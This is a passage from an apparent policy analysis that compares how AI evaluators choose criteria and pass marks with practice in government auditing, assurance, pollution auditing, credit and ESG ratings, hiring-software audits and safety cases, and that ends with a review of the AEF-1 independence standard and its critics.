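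Canada's rules are stricter. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada asks the most senior official of the audited department to acknowledge in writing that the criteria are suitable. If the official refuses, the auditors must record a clear case for going ahead, and should disclose the disagreement in their report. They also publish every criterion and its source, and word each criterion as an expectation that the department either met or did not meet. In one of the office's examples, the auditors expected three departments to have "regularly measured their service performance to identify service quality issues".

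AI evaluators have a reason to be careful about disclosure that most government auditors lack, because a developer that sees the test questions could train its model on them. But an evaluator can disclose its pass mark, scoring rules and a few sample tasks while keeping the other tasks secret. It could then publish any objection the developer made to the pass mark, and its own reply.

Performance auditors are also modest about their conclusions. INTOSAI considers a formal opinion like the one on financial statements impossible in a performance audit, and India's national audit office, the CAG, does not normally expect an overall opinion either. Performance audit reports answer particular questions instead. However, Canadian law requires a formal opinion in "special examinations" of state-owned corporations. Before starting work, the examiner must give the corporation's audit committee or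 board a plan that includes the criteria, so the examiner can't fit them to the results later. In the final report, the examiner uses those criteria to give an opinion on whether there is reasonable assurance that the corporation's systems have no significant deficiencies.

### From criterion to finding: the 2020 census

GAO's audits of the cost of the 2020 US census used criteria that GAO had written itself. It published them in 2009 in a guide to estimating the cost of government programmes, after specialists in government and industry had commented on a draft. Under the guide, a reliable estimate is comprehensive, well documented, accurate and credible.

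GAO's auditors divide each characteristic into specific practices and rate each practice from 1 (not met) to 5 (fully met). The average determines the rating for the characteristic, which is "substantially met" from 3.5 upwards. For instance, credibility depends on four practices, including an analysis of risk and an independent estimate for comparison. If an agency scored 3, 3, 1 and 1 on them, the average would be:

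(3 + 3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2

GAO would call this "minimally met". It counts an estimate as reliable only if all four characteristics are at least substantially met, so a strong score on one cannot make up for a weak score on another.

In June 2016, GAO reported on the Census Bureau's estimate of about $12.5 billion. The estimate partially met the guide's standards for being comprehensive and accurate, but only minimally met those for documentation and credibility. One problem was that the bureau had analysed risk for only part of the costs. GAO concluded that the estimate was not reliable, and the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, agreed with its recommendations. The department raised the estimate to $15.6 billion in 2017. When GAO applied the same criteria to the new estimate in 2018, it passed on everything except documentation, which was enough to fail it under GAO's rule. Records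 for two of the largest field operations were missing or did not support the numbers.

GAO had therefore written the criteria, measured the estimate against them and given the verdict, as METR did in its Frontier Risk Report. But GAO had published its pass mark years earlier and used it on many other agencies, so the bureau could predict what would count as failure. The $3 billion increase also suggests that the criteria had identified a real weakness, although costs rose for several reasons and this is only one case. The ratings still involve judgement, since two auditors could disagree about whether a practice deserves a 3 or a 4. Such a disagreement could change the verdict when the average is close to the pass mark of 3.5.

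### Threats and safeguards in the Yellow Book

GAO has its own version of the threats-and-safeguards approach, and it covers performance audits as well as financial ones. GAO's *Independence* lists seven threats. Self-interest, self-review and familiarity are close to the threats of the same names in the accountants' code. The other four are:

- **Bias:** political, ideological or social convictions lead the auditor to take a position that is not objective.
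- **Undue influence:** pressure from outside the audit organisation affects the auditor's judgement.
- **Management participation:** the auditor performs management's functions.
- **Structural:** the audit office's place within government affects its objectivity.

GAO defines the self-review threat in terms of "nonaudit services", such as designing a computer system for an agency and later auditing it. Choosing criteria is part of the audit, so this definition does not cover an auditor who writes them. INTOSAI's definition is broader and includes any case in which auditors have to evaluate a judgement from a previous engagement. It would cover the evaluator who set a 50% pass mark in March and has to reconsider it in June.

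Bias is probably the most useful addition for AI. GAO's examples include an auditor whose preconceptions about a programme's objectives are strong enough to affect their objectivity. Many people become AI evaluators because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, while others think that fear is exaggerated. Either view could affect where someone sets a pass mark, even without a financial interest in the result. Excluding everyone with strong views would leave few experts, so a panel with a mix of views is a more practical safeguard.

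GAO's examples of undue influence include outside interference with the scope of an audit, unreasonable time limits, and authority to overrule the auditors on the content of their report. By this standard, Anthropic's general veto over METR's early reviews was a threat to METR's independence, even though Anthropic never used it.

The safeguards are familiar, such as using an uninvolved reviewer or having a second audit organisation redo part of the work. GAO also has a rule for threats discovered after publication. If knowing about the threat would have changed the report, the auditors must tell its recipients, remove it from their website and post a notice saying so. AI evaluators could adopt this rule unchanged.

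The listed safeguards protect an auditor's objectivity, but none of them helps the auditor choose a better criterion. Performance auditors handle that choice separately, through the rules on suitable sources, discussion and publication.

Both sets of rules also depend on the auditor's legal position. GAO accepts that an audit office may be independent if, for example, the legislature confirms its head's appointment and oversees any removal. The law may also prevent the audited body from abolishing the office or interfering with its reports. GAO's own head serves a single 15-year term, and GAO has a statutory right to agencies' records. It can't give agencies orders, but it reports to Congress, which controls their budgets. METR, Apollo and Transluce have no comparable protection. They get access through agreements with developers, and no legislature has to consider their reports.

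### When no suitable criteria exist

Under the IAASB's framework, if the proposed criteria are unsuitable, assurance providers can narrow the subject to something for which suitable criteria exist, or select or develop other criteria. If neither works, the client can ask for a different kind of engagement.

Narrowing the engagement is often the easiest option, for instance to whether a developer ran the tests its framework requires. But the developer may then ask for assurance only on the easy parts. IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2021) tells practitioners to consider whether the omissions cast doubt on the engagement's purpose, and whether somebody chose the remaining parts because they make the company look good.

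Developing other criteria takes longer, and they must have the same five characteristics as any others. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, Canadian auditors who discover midway that a criterion is unsuitable must revise it if practicable and ask the audited body to acknowledge the revision. Revising a criterion is reasonable when the original was unworkable, but harder to defend if the auditors have already seen a score that fails under the old criterion and passes under the new one.

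The remaining option is an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the accountant reports facts without drawing a conclusion. The procedures must be specific enough that another accountant following them would expect to get equivalent results. Words such as "evaluate" and "examine" are too vague unless the report describes what the accountant did. The client must acknowledge that the procedures suit the purpose of the engagement.

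Suppose a government department asks an evaluator to report on a model in this form. The main part of the report might look like this:

| Procedure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Compare the identifier of the tested model with the developer's release record. | The identifiers matched. |
| Run each of the 200 tasks in list A once, with a web browser and a four-hour limit. | The model solved 84 tasks. The browser stopped working during 3 of the 116 failures. |
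| Run each task nine more times under the same conditions, and count the tasks solved at least once in ten attempts. | The model solved 131 tasks at least once. |
| Select 40 transcripts at random. Have two people mark them without seeing the software's grades. | Both people agreed with the software on 38. They marked the other 2 as failures, and the software had marked them as successes. |
| Compare the one-attempt result with the developer's published figure. | The developer had reported 71 solved tasks, which is 13 fewer. |

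The report would also name the department that agreed to the procedures. It would state that the evaluator gives no opinion on whether the model is safe, and that the evaluator might have found other things if it had performed more procedures. It would not call the tasks "dangerous" or the difference of 13 "significant", because both words express a judgement.

The department could now apply any pass mark. If it allowed a maximum of 50%, the model would pass on one attempt (42%) and fail on ten (65.5%), so the department would also have to decide which result to use. A report with only the one-attempt result would have hidden that choice. The choice of procedures can therefore affect the verdict as much as an opinion would, and it matters that the department chose them rather than the developer.

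Agreed-upon procedures suit test scores much better than broad questions about risk. METR could not have used them to report that AI agents "plausibly" had the means to start a rogue deployment, because another evaluator could not verify plausibility by repeating a procedure. But agreed-upon procedures need very little legal backing. A contract and access to the model are enough, and AI evaluators often have both.

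### Sustainability reports and the new ethics standards

Companies have often used their own measures to report on their emissions, working conditions or community projects. An assurance provider who checks these reports is in a similar position to an evaluator who judges a developer against the developer's own threshold. The IAASB warns that companies have more opportunity for bias when they select or develop the criteria, and tells practitioners to be particularly careful about neutrality.

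One of its examples concerns a company that teaches hygiene and wants to report how many people it has reached. In the first year, it multiplies the number of people who enrol by the size of an average family. With 1,000 enrolments and an average family of five, the result would be 5,000. Later the company starts to record who finishes the course, who has attended before, and how many people at home each person discussed it with. Suppose 500 new people finish, and each has discussed the course with two others:

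500 × (1 + 2) = 1,500

The company has changed what it counts, so it has not necessarily reached fewer people. The IAASB accepts such changes if the company has a reasonable basis for them and explains them in its report. It expects stronger reasons once a company's reporting is well established, and it does not consider criteria neutral if the company changes them arbitrarily to remove bad results.

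An evaluator could apply the same test when a developer revises a threshold. Anthropic's clarification of "doubling the rate of progress" would probably pass, since the old wording was ambiguous and the company published the change. A developer that raised a threshold just before its new model reached it would need a much better explanation. IAASB also suggests asking whether a company uses the reported information in its own decisions. If a developer's leaders ignore a test when deciding whether to release a model, the evaluator should ask why the developer wants assurance on it.

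A public process does not guarantee usable criteria either. The IAASB describes a health regulator that consults properly and then asks hospitals for the percentage of patients who received an "appropriate care package" within seven days of discharge. The measure is unsuitable because nobody has defined "appropriate" or decided how to count the seven days. A criterion based on "meaningful" help with a biological weapon would have the same defect, even if a government adopted it after a long consultation.

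Established criteria for sustainability have since begun to replace companies' own. The International Sustainability Standards Board issued its first two standards in June 2023, and the European Union has written its own for large companies. Ethics rules followed in January 2025, when IESBA published the International Ethics Standards for Sustainability Assurance (IESSA), which apply to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. They use the same five threats, safeguards and test of what a reasonable and informed third party would think. But they cover anyone who provides sustainability assurance, so an engineering firm that checks a factory's emissions would follow the same rules as an accountant.

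IESSA is good evidence that threats and safeguards can work outside accountancy, but weaker evidence that they can work without accepted criteria. Its independence rules apply when a company reports under a general-purpose framework (one designed for a wide range of readers) and the information is either required by law or published to help people make decisions. IESBA also can't discipline an engineering firm, so a government or regulator has to adopt the standards and enforce them. AI evaluators could follow IESSA voluntarily, but no authority has adopted it for their work, so none could penalise them for breaching it.

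### The resident bank examiner

Anthropic compared the METR staff working inside the company to resident bank examiners, government officials who work full-time on a single large bank. The comparison is a good one for access. Resident examiners read internal records, talk to staff and see problems develop, while a visitor might see only the finished accounts.

Bank examiners get their criteria from their agencies. American bank regulators share a rating system called CAMELS, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners rate each from 1 (best) to 5, and give the bank an overall rating that is not simply the average. Much of this is judgement, especially for management, but some consequences depend on fixed numbers. For example, a bank whose total capital is below 8% of its risk-weighted assets counts as undercapitalised and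 must submit a plan to restore its capital.

Suppose a bank has capital of 9.5 billion against risk-weighted assets of 100 billion, a ratio of 9.5%. The examiners decide that it will never recover 2 billion of its loans, and that it must write them off. If those loans carried their full weight in the calculation, the new ratio is:

7.5 ÷ 98 ≈ 7.7%

The bank's managers may think the examiners are too pessimistic about the loans, but they can't argue that 7.7% is good enough. A regulator can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its directors. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, the law generally requires the regulator to put the bank into receivership or a similar process within 90 days.

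METR has no such power at Anthropic. It can publish its findings without the company's approval, which bank examiners usually can't do because their ratings are confidential. But no agency has given METR a rating scale, and Anthropic can end the arrangement, while a bank can't refuse to be examined.

Working closely with a bank creates a familiarity threat, which the law partly addresses. A senior examiner who has recently spent months on one bank must wait a year before taking a job there. AI evaluators could copy this rule in their contracts. But good access, agreed ratings and legal powers do not guarantee prompt action. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them in time.

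### The safety case

In some dangerous industries, the operator must argue that its operations are safe, and a regulator decides whether to accept the argument. The argument and its supporting evidence are called a safety case. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A company may not operate an installation in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

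AISI and other researchers have proposed safety cases for AI models, and Anthropic's August risk report already looks something like one, with its core argument set out in numbered claims. Safety cases suit a field with few standard tests because the developer can use any relevant evidence. The developer must also show that the model is safe enough, so an evaluator who finds the argument weak does not need to prove that the model is dangerous.

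However, someone still has to decide what "safe enough" means. British employers must generally reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the Health and Safety Executive has published numbers to guide the decision. It treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers in almost any circumstances, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

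Suppose 150 people work on a platform and each has a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000. A new fire barrier would halve that risk for 20 years. The number of deaths it would be expected to prevent is:

150 × 1/4,000 × 20 = 0.75

If the barrier costs £3 million, that is £4 million for each death prevented. The operator and the regulator could disagree about whether this is grossly disproportionate, but both know that is the question they have to answer. Nobody has set comparable limits for the risk that an AI model will help cause a pandemic, and estimates of that risk would be far less certain.

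METR's review of Anthropic's February report is the nearest AI equivalent to a regulator's decision on a safety case. If a regulator found an offshore safety case as poorly supported as METR found Anthropic's report, it could withhold acceptance, even when other evidence suggested that the platform was probably safe. METR's criticism had no legal effect on the model. METR could still keep a clear record, and it published both versions of its review with an appendix on the differences. It also promised another update if Anthropic's final wording materially affected its opinions.

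The European AI Office has more of the regulator's role. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict or recall a model. But developers do not need the Commission's acceptance before they release a model, so it may have to act after the model is in use.

Safety cases can also fail when outsiders check them. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the Nimrod's long service showed it was safe anyway. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, had supported the safety case without properly reading the reports behind it.

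## What happens when assessors choose their own yardsticks?

Professional rules set out how assessors should behave when they write their own criteria, but not how assessors actually behave. Researchers have measured that behaviour in several industries. In some, the law fixes both what the assessor measures and what counts as a pass, while in others the assessor chooses one or both. The cases also differ in who pays the assessor.

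| Case | Who fixes the measure? | Who fixes the pass mark? | Who pays the assessor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | The law | The law | The factory, or a central fund in an experiment |
| ESG ratings | Each rating agency | Nobody; the agency gives a score | Investors |
| Credit ratings of mortgage bonds | Each rating agency | Each rating agency | The bond's issuer |
| Audits of hiring software in New York City | The city | Nobody | The employer or the software's vendor |
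| Audits of large online platforms in the EU | Mostly the auditor | Mostly the auditor | The platform |

These industries differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot prove what caused what. The Gujarat case, however, includes a randomised experiment.

### Pollution auditors and a legal limit

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons and reports its pollution readings to the state regulator. Each pollutant has a legal limit, such as 150 milligrams per cubic metre for suspended particles from a boiler.

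The system already had safeguards familiar from financial auditing. A firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, would cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

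Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years at 233 factories chosen at random from a sample of 473. They assigned each of the 233 an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

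Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also visited a sample of factories that were still under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors had placed 73% of their readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

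Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system were 28.8 percentage points more likely than the colleges to report a reading within the limit. The new system cut this gap by 23.4 points, which left:

28.8 − 23.4 = 5.4 percentage points

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

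Average pollution from the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest ones cut their emissions, but the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Factories had good reason to take an honest report seriously, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the study.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise when it began.

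Auditors had no say over the limit of 150 under either system. If an auditor reported 140 and a college measured 180 a few days later, the regulator could see that the reading was probably wrong and that the error had changed the verdict. If auditors could also set the limit, one who wanted to please a factory could truthfully report 180 and argue for a limit of 200. The college's visit would then confirm the reading, much as a second team would confirm that a model had solved 84 of 200 tasks.

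### ESG ratings that disagree

Investors who want shares in responsible companies often consult ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. ESG agencies form their own view of a company, whereas assurance providers check the company's own sustainability report. Each agency decides what to include, how to measure it and how much weight to give it. Investors pay for the ratings, so a company cannot shop around for a lenient agency as a factory in Gujarat could.

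The agencies still disagree a great deal. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. For credit ratings, the equivalent figure is 0.99. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of how reliably several raters judge the same things, was 0.55, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions.

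Agencies can disagree for different reasons. Suppose two of them rate a clothing company out of 10. Both give equal weight to pollution and labour practices, and both score pollution at 6. The first judges labour practices by staff turnover and gives 8, while the second counts lawsuits by workers and gives 4. Their overall ratings are:

(6 + 8) ÷ 2 = 7 and (6 + 4) ÷ 2 = 5

The whole difference comes from measurement. If the second agency had also scored labour practices at 8 but given them only a quarter of the weight, its rating would have been 6.5, and the difference would have come from weights. If it had added a score for lobbying, which the first agency ignores, the ratings would also have differed in scope.

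To find out how much each source matters, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each agency combined them. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%. With an alternative method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little, so most of the disagreement would remain even if the agencies used identical weights.

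An agency that gave a company a high score in one category also tended to give it high scores in others. This "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for which company and category the agency was scoring. One possible reason is that analysts specialise in particular companies and let their general impression of a company affect each score. Another is that some agencies refuse to give a good score to a company that leaves a question unanswered, whatever its performance.

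The study can't show which agency is right, because nobody has a true ESG score to compare the ratings with. Some disagreement is reasonable, since one investor may care more about emissions and another about working conditions. Disagreement over measurement is harder to justify if the agencies are supposed to be observing the same facts. Even so, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings, because that would lock in an imperfect measure and give companies a stable target to manipulate.

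### A rating agency that needed customers

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. They write their own criteria, including how much protection against losses a bond needs to earn the top rating, AAA. The bond's issuer usually pays for the rating. In the market for bonds backed by commercial mortgages, an issuer asks several agencies for preliminary views and then decides which to hire. Chu (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information*, compares this to an auction in which each agency's bid is its standard for a AAA rating.

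A mistake by Standard & Poor's (S&P) let researchers observe an agency that badly needed business. In July 2011, after questions from investors, S&P found that it had been using conflicting methods to rate "fusion" deals, which combine large and small commercial mortgages. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion deal that was about to close. Issuers then stopped hiring it for fusion deals for more than a year. In September 2012, S&P published new criteria that some people in the market considered lenient, and it began to win work again within weeks.

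*Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) examines 153 fusion deals from 2008 to 2014. Each deal is divided into slices called tranches. Holders of senior tranches are paid first, and holders of junior tranches bear the first losses. Two or more agencies often rate the same tranche, so Baghai and Becker could compare S&P's rating with those of Moody's and Fitch without estimating the tranche's true quality.

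Before July 2011, S&P had not disagreed with these rivals on any tranche in the fusion deals Baghai and Becker examined. Afterwards, its ratings were about 0.1 notches higher than theirs on average, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+. All three agencies give AAA to most senior tranches, which leaves little room for disagreement. Excluding the tranches that all three had rated AAA raised the difference to between 0.2 and 0.3 notches.

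The difference appeared in larger deals and in deals from the biggest issuers, which were presumably worth more to S&P. It did not appear in other kinds of commercial mortgage deal, where S&P had kept its customers. This pattern fits a commercial motive better than an honest change of mind about risk, but the effect was small. The published version of the study, Baghai and Becker's *Reputations and credit ratings* (2020), reports that S&P won back some of its lost business while it eased its standards, though changes to its prices may have contributed. Baghai and Becker suggest that an agency with a damaged reputation can use optimistic ratings to regain market share.

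The American securities regulator was more direct. In SEC (2015), its head of enforcement said that S&P had loosened its criteria to obtain business and then obscured the changes. S&P would pay more than $58 million to settle the charges, plus $19 million to two states. In one order, it admitted some facts about using a different method in 2011 from the one it had disclosed, and agreed not to rate fusion deals for a year. In another, on the 2012 criteria, it neither admitted nor denied the findings, but agreed to retract a misleading article that had made the criteria look conservative.

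The violations concerned disclosure, internal controls and record-keeping. American law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of credit ratings or the methods behind them, so it would have been much harder to punish S&P for choosing lenient criteria if it had described them accurately. The SEC could show that S&P's actions didn't match its statements, but it had no official standard for how much protection a AAA bond needs.

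An agency can also keep its criteria and override the result. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) studied 916 CDOs (pools of debt sold in tranches) issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each deal that one agency rated AAA with the share that its own model supported. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model-supported share, that share averaged 42.6%, but the agency rated an average of 69.4% AAA. The managers' experience and the deals' extra protections did not explain these adjustments, and deals with larger adjustments later had more downgrades. An evaluator's published pass mark would likewise offer little protection if the evaluator could make unexplained exceptions to it.

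### A bias measure without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 specifies what audits of hiring software must measure but doesn't set a passing score. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to help decide whom to hire or promote have had to get an independent audit of it for race and sex bias every year and publish the results.

The auditor divides the rate at which the software selects each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 30 of 100 women and 33 of 100 men, the ratio for women is:

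0.30 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.91

Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law does not adopt that figure. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although job applicants might then sue under other laws.

Auditors also have choices to make before they calculate anything. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city leaves it largely to them to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can also exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, if the published summary discloses this. Suppose the software selected 10 of 100 women and 25 of 100 men in the first half of a year, then 40 of 100 women and 42 of 100 men in the second half. The ratio for the whole year is:

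(50 ÷ 200) ÷ (67 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.75

For the second half alone, it is 40 ÷ 42, or about 0.95. The later figure may be better if the vendor repaired the software in July, but the city's formula doesn't specify which figure to use.

Few employers have published an audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must show to job applicants. That is under 5% of employers for each document. The rest had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement and lets employers decide whether theirs does. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Those employers may have had fair software, or employers with worse results may have found reasons not to publish.

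Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They note that even some auditors who have done this work say it is not a full evaluation of a hiring tool. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the ratios themselves and the reliability of the data among the problems. They have a commercial interest because they work for Eticas, an auditing firm that has built software for these audits. However, the rules they are criticising create work for their firm.

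The auditors' independence was in dispute. *Auditing Work* (2024) reports interviews with 16 people involved in these audits, who disagreed about what makes someone a legitimate auditor. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and that the agency has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. Better enforcement should produce more published ratios, but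 employers and applicants will still have to decide what ratio is acceptable.

### Platform audits in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors to give a verdict as well as a measurement. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. For each obligation, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative opinion. The Act protects the auditor's independence in familiar ways. For example, the fee can't depend on the result, and the firm can't have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.

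The European Commission added detailed rules in Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which require the auditor to define the criteria for each obligation and state how large a deviation would affect the conclusion. The platform must supply any benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor takes these into account. An AI evaluator who starts from a developer's own thresholds is in a similar position, although the platform's auditor also has a law to interpret.

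How much the law helps auditors depends on the obligation. The largest platforms must publish a report on content moderation at least every six months, and any auditor can check the dates. They must also take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks, such as harm to children. Brown observed that the lack of benchmarks made the second kind of obligation much harder for auditors to assess than the first.

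Suppose two platforms each reduce the number of self-harm videos they recommend to teenagers by 30%. One platform's auditor compares this with doing nothing and gives a positive opinion. The other platform's auditor compares it with a competitor's 60% reduction and gives a negative opinion. Both auditors may be independent and may have measured correctly, but a reader who sees only the opinions will conclude that the second platform is worse. The Act requires only one audit a year, so the reader can't expect a second firm's opinion on the same platform.

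### How far the results carry over to AI

The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that changing who chooses, pays and checks assessors can make them report measurements more honestly. The same should be true of AI test scores, which could even be easier to check, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the evaluator tested. But the experiment provides no evidence that independently paid assessors set better pass marks, because the auditors didn't set any. Developers also may not respond as the factories did, because the factories faced penalties from a regulator, whereas developers mostly act on an evaluator's verdict by choice.

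ESG agencies disagree even though they don't take fees from the companies they assess, an independence many people want for AI evaluators. Evaluators that refuse payment from developers should expect the same difficulty when they choose their own measures, though the size of the disagreement could be very different. Whether a model can complete certain hacking tasks is a much narrower question than whether a company is sustainable, but whether a developer could lose control of its AI agents may be just as broad. The rater effect is also a reason for caution about embedded evaluators, who judge many aspects of a single developer and could let their general impression of it affect each finding.

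The credit rating evidence applies most directly to evaluators who compete for paying clients. METR and Transluce do not charge for their assessments, so they have less reason to loosen a standard to win business. Illinois's compulsory audits could create a larger paid market from 2028, where loosened standards would be harder to detect than they were at S&P. Baghai and Becker could compare three agencies' ratings of the same tranches, and Griffin and Tang could see which deals later ran into trouble. But few AI models are assessed by two outside evaluators on the same question, and mistakes may take years to appear.

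Employers who took part under New York's law provided independent calculations, but these gave no basis for deciding when to stop using the software. Reporting standards such as STREAM have the same limitation. The low number of published audits is less relevant to the largest AI developers, because laws such as California's determine coverage mainly by computing power and revenue, so developers have less room to decide that they are exempt.

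The European audits are the closest match. They use an assurance method based on ISAE 3000, the audited company pays, and the law combines precise duties with vague ones. In Illinois, too, audit firms could agree on whether a developer ran the tests it promised but not on whether those tests were good enough.

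## Which safeguards still work, and which must be added?

An evaluator may give a misleading verdict because it wants to please the developer, or because it chose a poor pass mark in good faith. The accountants' code mostly addresses the first problem. AI evaluators have already adopted many of the code's safeguards, but they have done much less to guard against poor pass marks.

### What evaluators have promised

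The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published its AEF-1 standard in December 2025. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest, and disclose any conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist covers more specific points, such as whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor. AEF-1 also covers working conditions, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises. The evaluator needs at least open-ended access to query the model, enough time and computing power, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the results.

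Evaluators wrote this standard, AEF-1, for themselves. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and METR (2025) reported that its staff contributed to AEF-1. Evaluators know better than most people what pressure developers can apply, but they also have an interest in rules they can easily meet.

In September 2026, after developers had promised to embed evaluators, the Forum published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it at first, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five minimum conditions:

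- Developers do not own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and offer no reward that depends on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- Developers embed several evaluation organisations and let them publish how their conclusions differ.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Developers may redact information only through a time-limited process and for narrow reasons, such as security or privacy.
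- Developers do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

Only developers can grant most of these conditions, and none of the five concerns where the pass mark should be.

Apollo Research had already published its own rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses pay that depends on the outcome of its work, and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Nobody with a financial interest in a developer works on evaluations of that developer. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

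Unlike METR, Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate. This creates a self-interest threat, but evaluators that refuse fees still need funding. Transluce discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, so a reader could worry that it will be lenient towards its OpenAI donors or harsh on behalf of its Anthropic donors, but the reader at least knows how much each group gave.

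### The gaps that critics found

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AEF-1 standard is full of loopholes. He imagines a man who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. A charity belonging to one of the company's investors funds the organisation. While the man is evaluating the company, it offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

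The easiest gap to close concerns recent and future jobs. The checklist covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, whereas the journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found from METR's own disclosures that one person on its assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with the company about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. An evaluator can therefore disclose a conflict that the checklist misses, but only if it thinks to do so. In another of Bak-Coleman's cases, a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. That report's checklist did not include the researcher's recent job.

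Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor held. He cites Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and now works with OpenAI, but accepts that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over it. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

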